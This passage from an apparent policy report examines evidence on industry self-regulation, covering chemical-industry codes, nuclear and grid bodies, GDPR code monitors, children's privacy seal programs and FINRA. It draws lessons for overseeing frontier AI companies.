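King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the total with that expected of a plant of the same size in the same industry. Firms whose plants were dirtier than their sector's norm were more likely to join the program. Members then improved more slowly than other firms, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when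 they looked only at changes within each firm, but that test was weak because few firms had joined or left during the period. They concluded, reasonably, that the program probably had not helped its members improve and that the evidence of harm was less certain.

After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, it may have helped the industry as a whole even though its members looked no better. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

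A later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that would make a firm more likely to join without affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Their earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana, so any change in pollution there is more likely to come from the program.

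By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, about as much as the industry normally cuts in four years. The method would fail if a company like Dow learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana. The estimate also changed a good deal during the research. The draft, which used fewer plants, found no effect on pollution relative to plant size in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in a few. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

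The results for accidents point the other way. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. There were 304 of these, according to their slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

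Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The large benefit appears only after correcting for the kind of firm that joins. That correction implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the program, almost four times the rate at other firms' plants. This is hard to believe, and the result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The smaller figure seems more plausible and would still be a worthwhile improvement.

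Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the same program reduced accidents but not pollution because improving safety was cheaper and brought a higher financial return. A plant can prevent many accidents if its managers pay attention. Workers want to avoid being hurt or killed, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the pollutants.

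If the same pattern holds in AI, a code without penalties should work best for commitments that companies already have reasons to keep, such as protecting model weights from theft, and worst for commitments to delay a profitable release.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association answered King and Lenox's criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 it also required members to have their management systems certified by accredited outside auditors. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

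The chemical industry came closest to testing outside monitoring alone when its trade association added outside checks to an existing code while expulsion remained the main threat. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

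King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would let the program "achieve its promise", so the results are disappointing. One likely reason is that auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that it had reached a particular level of emissions, according to Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft. A heavily polluting plant could therefore pass even a rigorous audit. According to the same draft, the law already covered 75 percent of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left less for the program to improve. Lenient auditing may also have contributed, but the studies did not test for it.

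The result also fits the second row of the table, in which the monitor finds more breaches but little happens to the firm. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

The chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect that audits alone will make AI models safer if they check only whether a company has a safety framework and follows its own procedures. Such audits may have other benefits, such as giving officials better information.

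### Which firms keep their promises

Regulators can also make a private promise more credible by watching the firms that make it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

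In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined a program in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for firms that monitored themselves and reported their own violations. On average, plants that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found clear improvement among plants with clean records, but no evidence of it among plants with bad ones. Regulators also inspected the clean plants less often afterward, which seems sensible because it freed inspectors to visit the others.

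King and Lenox also found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, so voluntary codes may attract the firms they are least able to change.

The finding about explicit threats can be reconciled with DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which the SRO acts only because the government might step in. The government in that model is always ready to investigate anyone, which is closer to Short and Toffel's heavy surveillance than to an explicit threat. A plant that makes a promise because an inspector has just threatened it may mainly want the inspector to go away. Regulators may also be threatening plants that have problems their compliance records don't fully capture, in which case the threat itself may do less harm than it appears to.

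Hassabis and others proposed an AI standards body soon after the government put export controls on Anthropic's models. If Short and Toffel's results carry over, commitments companies make under that kind of pressure will need closer monitoring than those they make when inspections are routine.

### Three industries that added public power

Electricity, nuclear power and cars all combined private rules with a public authority, but none of them tests the monitor alone.

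| Case | What changed in checking | What changed in penalties and public power |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside auditors certified management systems | Little |
| Electricity grid, from 2007 | Formal compliance audits | Binding standards, federal approval and large fines |
| Nuclear plants, from 1979 | Industry peer review | Stricter federal regulation after the same accident |
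| European cars, from 2009 | Little | Binding targets for each company and fines |

The American grid connects 5,800 major power plants, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, and a mistake by one company can cut off another company's customers. For decades the industry's reliability council, now called NERC, wrote voluntary standards. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated the standards, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory ones. Since 2007 NERC has enforced standards approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, with fines that could reach $1 million per violation per day.

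Comparing blackouts before and after 2007 would reveal little, because very large blackouts are rare, weather causes many of the smaller ones, and the standards, audits and fines all changed together. Texas offers better evidence. After a cold spell caused power cuts there in 2011, federal officials and NERC recommended that power plants prepare for winter, but the guidance was voluntary. In February 2021 many unprepared plants failed in the cold, and more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power. Mandatory cold-weather standards followed. NERC could thus have binding power over some risks and still be ignored on another where it had only given advice.

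The nuclear power industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and it shares its assessments with the plant's executives but not the public. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

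The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most encouraging precedent for an industry body, but it had unusual advantages. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little business by being careful. Each company also had a strong financial interest in the others' safety, because federal law makes all reactor operators contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

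The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in plant safety came from peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, damage that INPO and federal inspectors had missed for years. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely and no law makes them pay for one another's disasters.

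In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that their new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The Commission said it would propose a law if they failed. The target applied to the industry as a whole, so no single company was responsible for meeting it. In 2008 the average new car in the EU still emitted about 154 grams.

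A 2009 EU regulation gave each carmaker its own target, designed to bring average emissions from new cars down to 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015, and fined companies for every excess gram on every car they sold. The average fell below 130 in 2013 and was about 120 in 2015. Official emissions fell by a little over 2 grams a year before 2007 and by about 5 grams a year from then until 2015. This case is better evidence about penalties than about monitors, because authorities relied on the same kind of official test data throughout. But fuel prices, a recession and national car taxes also affected what people bought.

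Some of the faster progress also appeared only in the official tests. In 2001, cars emitted roughly 9 percent more on the road than in those tests. By 2015 the gap had grown to about 40 percent, as manufacturers became better at exploiting the test. Official emissions fell by about 30 percent over those years, while emissions on the road fell by perhaps 10 percent. The fines gave manufacturers a strong reason to meet the target, and the weak test let them do much of it without reducing emissions on the road.

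## The record of accredited monitors in data protection

European carmakers faced large fines, but the official test was weak enough to exploit. A GDPR code should work better, because an accredited monitor checks the members and a regulator can still fine them. Such codes have been available to industries since May 2018, long enough to see whether firms join and whether the monitors act. The United States has had a similar arrangement for children's privacy for more than twenty years, and at least two of its monitors did too little.

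### What a monitor must prove

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, sets out typical requirements for monitors in its *Luxembourgish accreditation requirements for a GDPR code of conduct monitoring body*. These requirements follow eight headings from the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, including independence, expertise and complaint handling.

A monitor inside the association that owns the code needs its own staff, managers and budget, and it can't be part of a member firm. It must be able to make decisions without anyone else's approval, and it needs enough money and staff for the number and size of the members and the risks of what they do with personal data.

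The CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, sets unusually specific requirements for expertise. Auditors need at least two years of audit experience. Technical staff need a degree in computing or a similar field and two years in information security, and legal staff need a master's degree in law and two years in data protection. Illinois requires only demonstrated competence from its AI auditors. Requirements as specific as Luxembourg's would be hard to set for frontier AI, because few people outside the companies have spent two years testing frontier models.

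The monitor must also have a public complaints procedure, and should give the complainant a decision or a progress report within a reasonable time, such as three months. The CNPD can inspect the complaint records at any time. The monitor must publish its decisions, including the number and type of complaints and any suspensions or exclusions. An authority can fine a monitor that neglects its duties up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

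Accreditation requirements can change a code before it takes effect. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published its accreditation criteria in February 2020, and the advertising association Autocontrol then reconsidered the monitor it had proposed in its draft code. The monitor the AEPD eventually accredited was still Autocontrol's own Advertising Jury.

### How many codes there are

After six years of the GDPR, there were two EU-wide codes, both for cloud computing, and six national ones, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). By November 2026, the European Data Protection Board's register held at least 29 codes, three of them EU-wide. This count combines the register's English pages (*Codes of conduct*) with a newer Italian version (*Codici di condotta*). It excludes entries that only record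 a country's accreditation requirements, and counts a German code for credit agencies once although it appears twice.

The number of codes has probably grown less than these figures suggest, because some codes in the register are older than the Commission's report. For example, four Italian codes had accredited monitors by March 2024. The lists also differ. The map from the French authority CNIL, *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), showed 21 codes in April and left out several that the Board lists.

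Twenty-nine codes is a small number, about one for each country that applies the GDPR. Austria and Italy account for 11 of the 26 national codes. The codes cover groups as different as insurance brokers, temporary work agencies, small medical practices and Danish parish councils. Six codes have no monitor in the register, mostly because they cover public bodies, which don't need one.

In at least five of the 23 codes with a named monitor, the monitor is the code's owner or part of that owner. The Dutch association of electricity and gas network operators monitors its own code. The EDPB's *Kodeksi ravnanja*, a Slovenian version of the register, lists internal monitors for Austrian internet providers and for European clinical research firms. An outsider has to trust that the authority properly checked how separate these monitors are from the rest of the association, and that it keeps checking.

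Only three of the 23 codes have more than one monitor. This weakens the authority's main threat, withdrawing accreditation. If a code loses its only monitor, the authority may have to suspend the whole code, which would also affect members that did nothing wrong. Hadfield and Clark wanted to limit each private regulator's market share for much the same reason. The cloud code of the association CISPE comes closer to their design, since three accredited firms can monitor it.

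### Why there are so few

The monitors mostly blame the authorities. SRIW, a German self-regulation association and the parent of the monitor SCOPE Europe, describes slow and confusing procedures in its *Report on the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Authorities disagreed about which of them should handle a code, which delayed some approvals and suspended others. They also questioned formatting and how the association ran itself. Some wanted the Board to review every change to an EU-wide code, even an editorial one. A monitor that wanted to work in several countries had to meet different requirements in each, even though the requirements had the same purpose.

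SRIW also mentions two legal risks. Competitors who draft detailed rules together may attract antitrust scrutiny, a problem that AI companies share. And a monitor that publicly lists a firm as compliant might be liable to a customer who relied on the list. SRIW wants a cap on that liability, as auditors have in some countries. A cap would attract more monitors but give them less reason to be careful.

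SRIW has an interest in easier approval because its subsidiary monitors codes. Other businesses made similar complaints to the European Commission, citing the need to set up an accredited monitor, authorities' lack of engagement and the long approval process. Their complaints lend some support to SRIW's account, but the firms that answer a Commission consultation on codes are probably the ones with a grievance.

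The authorities, by contrast, expect an association to submit a finished draft that adds something to the law, and they don't want the approval process to turn into a negotiation over the text. Nearly all the national authorities grew between 2020 and 2024, but only five think they have enough staff, and together they must handle more than 100,000 complaints a year. The Commission does not connect the staff shortage to codes, but an understaffed authority could plausibly give voluntary codes low priority.

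The Commission wants authorities to set clear deadlines and work more actively with associations. SRIW would go further and have authorities approve a code unless they can show that it conflicts with the GDPR. That would certainly produce more codes, but it would also let through codes that merely repeat the law, and having an accredited monitor check those would be of little value.

Joining a code brings most firms little benefit, which may be a bigger problem than slow approval. A firm can use membership as evidence that it complies, and an authority must take membership into account when it sets a fine, but the authority can still fine the firm. By the time of the Commission's report, authorities had imposed about 6,680 fines worth €4.2 billion, an average of about €630,000, though a few very large fines against technology companies account for much of the total. If a firm had a 1 percent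 chance each year of an average fine, and membership would halve that fine, joining would save it about €3,000 a year on average, which wouldn't pay for much of an audit.

Most firms therefore need another reason to join, and business customers can give them one. A company that hands personal data to a cloud provider must by law choose one that offers sufficient guarantees, and membership in an approved code helps a provider show that it does. This probably helps explain why all three EU-wide codes, two in cloud computing and one in clinical research, are for firms that handle data on behalf of other businesses. Frontier AI companies also have large business customers who could insist on a code. But those customers would mostly ask about reliability and data security, and have less reason to care whether a model might help a stranger make a biological weapon.

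Codes were unpopular even before the GDPR. *Codes of (Mis)conduct?* (Vander Maelen, 2020) compares the GDPR's provisions on codes with those of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The directive also encouraged industries to write codes, but in more than twenty years the national authorities jointly approved only one EU-wide code, for direct marketing. The three EU-wide codes approved in eight years under the GDPR are an improvement on that record. The directive did not require an accredited monitor, so the burden of setting one up can't explain why it produced so few codes.

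### SCOPE Europe and the cloud code

The EU Cloud Code of Conduct is probably the best place to see a GDPR monitor at work. Belgium's data protection authority approved the code in May 2021 and accredited SCOPE Europe to monitor it. Google and Microsoft have joined, among others. Providers commit individual services to the code, not the whole company. SCOPE Europe checks each service before listing it and every year afterward, and can also investigate after a complaint or a news report.

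The requirements are the same for every service, but a provider can choose among three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's own review and documents |
| 2 | The same, with outside audits or certificates covering part of the requirements |
| 3 | Outside audits or certificates covering all of the requirements |

SCOPE Europe reviews the evidence at every level, but at level 1 all of it comes from the provider. The monitor can therefore notice a missing policy or an inconsistent answer, but might miss a false answer that is well written. The AI audits that Brundage and colleagues place at their lowest level have a similar weakness, although those auditors test the model themselves. Level 3 is more reassuring if the outside auditors examined what the code requires, which an ordinary security certificate may not cover.

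Providers had declared more than 1,750 services under the voluntary code by the end of 2025, according to SCOPE Europe's *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* (2025). The number of companies is much smaller, because one large provider can declare hundreds of services.

The same review of the year covers new members, conferences and progress on a set of rules for sending data outside Europe. It does not mention any complaints, failed assessments, suspensions or exclusions. This omission does not show that there were none, because a monitor would not normally announce its failures in an annual newsletter for members. But the most prominent figure, 1,750, measures how popular the code is, not how strict the monitor is.

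If SCOPE Europe published its results and had never excluded anyone, there could be three explanations. Perhaps only careful providers apply, or perhaps SCOPE Europe accepts every application. It could also be that many services fail at first and their providers fix the problems before SCOPE Europe lists them, which would mean the monitor is doing its job well. The number of exclusions wouldn't show which explanation is right, but the number of services that had to change something before or after an assessment would help a good deal. The CNPD's rules on publication focus on complaints and sanctions, so a monitor could follow them without publishing that number.

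### American children's privacy programs

The United States offers firms a much larger reward for joining. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, can approve private programs with their own rules and checks. If a website or app follows an approved program's rules, the law treats it as complying with the FTC's rule. The program must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break its rules.

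The FTC will usually let a program deal with its own members first. This solves the GDPR's problem of weak benefits for members but makes a lenient monitor more dangerous. An American firm in a lax program may have less to fear from the FTC than a firm outside the program, whereas a European firm that fools its monitor still has to worry about the data protection authority.

The FTC approved the first program in 2001 and first removed one, run by Aristotle International, in August 2021. Earlier that year, FTC staff had warned Aristotle, which had been approved since 2012, that it might not have monitored its members well enough. Aristotle's reply did not satisfy them, and the company said it would withdraw. The case shows that a public authority can remove a weak monitor, but the removal came nine years after Aristotle's approval, and its members could advertise their approved status in the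 meantime.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and ran an approved children's privacy program. It told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but in 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. In 2017 it paid another $100,000 to New York's attorney general, who had found that it did not properly check children's websites for forbidden tracking by other companies.

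In its 2014 case, the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. It needed no special power over monitors to do this, because it can bring the same charge against almost any business that makes a false claim. It could presumably do the same to an AI auditor or to the planned standards body SAFA, if either advertised checks it did not carry out. A false claim about annual checks is easy to prove, but it would be much harder to punish careless checks this way.

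In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that about 5.4 percent of sites with TRUSTe's ordinary privacy seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites. He used 2006 ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited websites and looked for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

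This is adverse selection, and TRUSTe's requirements were not strict enough to prevent it. Edelman also reported that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not found that any of them required a member to change its practices. The Better Business Bureau checked applicants for its rival seal more strictly, and the sites that received it were slightly safer than average. So voluntary certification does not always lead to adverse selection, and a strict entry check seems to prevent it.

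Edelman's result has limits. SiteAdvisor tested for dangers that only partly overlap with the privacy promises TRUSTe certified. The comparison also doesn't show whether the seals changed the behavior of the sites that bought them. A site might have been even worse without TRUSTe, though it's hard to see how TRUSTe would have improved it when it received 3,416 complaints and required no changes.

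A GDPR code probably attracts better firms than TRUSTe did. A firm that joins one accepts oversight by a monitor as well as the regulator and gets little protection in return. This should discourage firms with something to hide, so a low rate of violations among members would be weak evidence that the monitor is effective.

Irwin Reyes and colleagues came closer to testing the children's programs in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018). They ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and recorded what data the apps sent and to whom. Most potentially violated the law. Few were certified by an approved program, and potential violations were common among those too. The tests did not rely on the monitors, but they captured certified apps at only one time, so they don't show whether the apps had improved since joining a program.

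In 2025 the FTC changed its rules to make the programs more open. The programs must now publish lists of the services they have certified, and give the FTC more detail about complaints and how they discipline members. The lists will let researchers see who belongs to each program, which is the minimum they need for a better study.

### What would measure an effect

No published study appears to measure whether an accredited GDPR monitor improves firms' compliance. The legal appraisals describe how the system should work and the register shows where it exists, but neither records how many violations monitors have prevented.

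The cloud code has enough services for a rough test, but perhaps not enough companies. If 1 percent of 1,750 services had a serious violation in a year, there would be about 18 violations, or about 9 if the monitor halved the rate. Researchers might detect that difference if the services were unrelated, but one mistake by a large provider could affect hundreds of them at once.

A study that followed providers before and after they joined a code would need the date each service joined, the level of evidence, and what the monitor made the provider change. It could measure violations by the data breaches that firms report to the authorities, though monitored firms may be better at noticing and reporting them.

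Italy accredited a monitor for its national telemarketing code in March 2024. Researchers could also track illegal calls there before and after that date, and over the same period in a country without such a code. They would have to allow for other changes in Italian enforcement and for the new complaint procedure, which may encourage people to report more calls.

Data protection authorities could produce the best evidence. They have opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative since the GDPR took effect. Inspecting even a few hundred firms, chosen at random from industries with a code, could show whether firms that join improve more than those that stay out, provided the authorities inspected members and non-members in the same way and repeated the inspections as more firms joined.

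## The record of self-regulatory organizations in finance

The conduct of American brokers is much better documented than that of the firms under Europe's privacy codes. FINRA publishes the disciplinary history of the people it oversees, along with many of their customers' complaints, and economists have used these records to follow more than a million careers. The records show that regulators and firms catch a lot of misconduct, and that many of the people responsible stay in the business. They don't show whether a government agency would do better, because very few brokers work outside FINRA.

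### How the SEC's role grew

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. According to a Cato Institute analysis, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this idea to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. Joining was voluntary, but members could give one another discounts that they refused to outsiders, so a broker who wanted to sell newly issued shares had little choice but to join.

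Some brokers did not join the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), and from the 1960s the SEC supervised them directly. Congress ended this arrangement in 1983 by requiring nearly all brokers to join, which freed SEC staff for other work. This shows that the SEC found the NASD convenient, but it doesn't show that the NASD supervised brokers better than the SEC did.

In the late 1960s trading grew so fast that brokers lost control of their paperwork. Many firms failed, and the New York Stock Exchange had been lax in enforcing its own rules on how much capital they had to hold. Congress decided that holding government power in reserve was not enough, and in 1975 it gave the SEC most of the powers it now has over FINRA, including the power to approve or rewrite its rules.

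The NASD's powers did not prevent the next scandal, which occurred on Nasdaq, the market it owned and policed. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 instead of $125. Within days of the first newspaper stories, dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks began using odd eighths, and the gap fell by nearly half.

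The SEC's 1996 report on the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) concluded that dealers had gained too much influence over it. The NASD had been slow to enforce rules against them but energetically pursued small trading firms that were cutting into the dealers' profits. The SEC censured the NASD, made it spend another $100 million on enforcement and surveillance over five years, and required it to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry.

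The SEC had been able to veto the NASD's rules for almost twenty years, but that power was little help when nobody enforced them. Two academics exposed the pattern because researchers had access to the price quotes. Outsiders could do the same for frontier AI only if the supervised body published enough of its test results and decisions.

In 2007 the NASD, which had by then sold Nasdaq, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Large brokers no longer had to satisfy two sets of examiners and two rulebooks. But the SEC could no longer compare two regulators of the same firms, and it had no other regulator to take over the members if FINRA failed. The reforms of 1996 may not last. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), published by the small news blog Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that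 FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority on its board. If the report is right, the SEC will have to decide whether to give up one of the main safeguards it demanded after the Nasdaq scandal.

### The warnings about Stanford

FINRA's worst known failure, which began before the merger, was in its oversight of a Texas brokerage owned by the financier Allen Stanford. Stanford sold investors about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua and used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. The brokerage was a member of the NASD and then of FINRA. After the SEC charged Stanford with fraud in February 2009, a special committee of FINRA's board reviewed what the examiners had known.

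The committee found that the self-regulatory organization had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, including a former Stanford employee. It hesitated partly because it doubted that Stanford's certificates of deposit were legally securities, and it had no authority over them if they were not. In 2007 Stanford paid a $10,000 fine for misleading sales material about the certificates, but it kept selling them until the SEC stepped in.

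The committee also looked at Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud, which had collapsed two months earlier. FINRA had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage and missed chances to ask harder questions. But the fraud was in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to oversee. FINRA responded by creating an office to follow up on signs of serious fraud. The committee also wanted Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers, which would have closed this gap and made FINRA much bigger, but Congress did not do so.

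Direct regulation would not necessarily have caught either man. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, and that its own examiners had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997. The SEC failed to follow up these warnings and missed Madoff's fraud, even though it had clear authority over his advisory business.

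### How many bad brokers stay

Most misconduct is much smaller. For *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2016), Egan, Matvos and Seru built a database of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at some point between 2005 and 2015. They call all of them financial advisers, although many were only brokers. They counted events such as regulatory sanctions and settled customer disputes as misconduct.

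About 7 percent of the financial advisers studied had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offense. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm at the same time. The median settlement was $40,000, and settlements together cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year.

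About half of financial advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Those who returned earned about 10 percent less and tended to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

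This is a disappointing result for FINRA, because customers could have avoided many repeat offenders by looking them up in its public database. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary retail customers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated residents, which suggests that many victims didn't know the database existed or how to read it.

Better publicity seems to reduce misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, compared firms over time and found that publicly naming those with high rates of misconduct was associated with a 10 percent reduction. The reduction is modest, but naming a company requires very little of a monitor, and frontier AI companies' customers include large businesses that would probably read such a list.

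None of this measures FINRA's overall effect. Without FINRA, the share of advisers who cheat their customers might be 7 percent or 20 percent, and a weaker regulator would also have recorded less cheating. The rehiring figures are more informative because they cover advisers who had already been caught. FINRA could have barred more of them, though some offenses were presumably too minor to justify it.

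### Deleted records

Some brokers got customers' allegations deleted from FINRA's public database by asking an arbitrator to expunge them. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016, covering about 12 percent of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators approved 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits.

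Brokers with earlier expungements were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had mostly been clearing innocent people, those brokers should have behaved about as well as others. Some brokers are falsely accused, and a fair system needs a way to clear their names.

Honigsberg and Jacob also tried to separate the effect of expunging a broker's record from the characteristics of the brokers who ask for it. Arbitrators are assigned at random and some are more lenient than others, so similar brokers can receive different decisions. Using these differences, they found that brokers who won an expungement were more likely to reoffend than those who were refused one. Expungement also improved brokers' long-term careers. Expungement itself therefore seems to have done some harm, perhaps because employers and customers could no longer see whom to avoid.

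FINRA has since made expungement harder. Under rules that took effect in 2023, many requests go to three specially trained arbitrators, who must all agree. The SEC had supervised the earlier system for years and had approved its rules.

An AI monitor would face similar requests from companies that had fixed a problem and wanted the finding removed from the public record. A company might have a good reason to ask if the finding was wrong. The evidence from brokers suggests that the monitor should correct the record but keep the original finding visible, unless it is confident that the finding was false.

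### Brokers who move to another regulator

A person barred by FINRA can no longer work in brokerage, but may still be able to sell insurance under a state license or work as an investment adviser. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, found that a little over a third of the advisers who left brokerage stayed registered under at least one other regulator. Advisers were significantly more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those with serious records disproportionately ended up in insurance, where each state has its own system. Switchers with a history of misconduct were also more likely to offend again.

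In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to push brokers with bad records out of the brokerage industry. According to *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025), the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave. Most of them stayed in financial services, however, and 98 percent were registered with state regulators to sell insurance. People who had committed misconduct under FINRA continued to commit it at high rates in insurance.

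FINRA's rules can change behavior even before they take effect, but some of the benefit to investors comes from shifting harm to insurance customers. The studies don't show how much of the later misconduct resulted from weaker supervision, because the people involved had also behaved badly under FINRA and might have continued wherever they worked.

The boundary matters at least as much in AI. A developer might avoid Thomas's computing threshold by putting a risky project into a smaller model or a separate company. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies that were plainly structured to evade the rules. That would help within the United States but do little about a developer that moved its riskiest work abroad.

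### FINRA and the SEC as examiners

FINRA examines its members more often than the SEC examines investment advisers. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 970 routine, risk-based examinations among about 3,200 member firms. If each covered a different firm, FINRA examined about 30 percent of its members. The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) reports that the agency examined about 14 percent of investment advisers in fiscal 2024 and projects 11 percent for fiscal 2026.

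| | Brokers under FINRA | Investment advisers under the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 3,200 | About 15,400 |
| Share examined in a year | About 30% (2025) | About 14% (fiscal 2024) |
| Average wait between examinations at that rate | A little over 3 years | About 7 years |

FINRA also conducted more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private funds' assets exceed banks'* reports that SEC staff examined 344 brokers in fiscal 2023, about a tenth of the industry. It also reports that 49 percent of brokers were examined, a figure that probably includes FINRA's examinations.

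Funding explains much of the gap. FINRA and its subsidiaries spent about $1.7 billion in 2025, mostly from industry fees, although some of that paid for market surveillance and services to other regulators. The SEC asked Congress for about $2.1 billion for fiscal 2026 to oversee more than 33,000 firms, funds and exchanges, and to review the disclosures of about 7,400 companies. An agency with FINRA's budget per firm could presumably examine as often. But Congress has not funded the SEC at that level, which supports Thomas's point that an industry body is easier to fund.

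Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* that the SEC lost 17.8 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025, more than five times the previous year's rate. They expect more examinations by correspondence, in which staff never visit the firm. The SEC counts these the same way as full inspections, so the published examination rate could hold steady even as examinations become less thorough.

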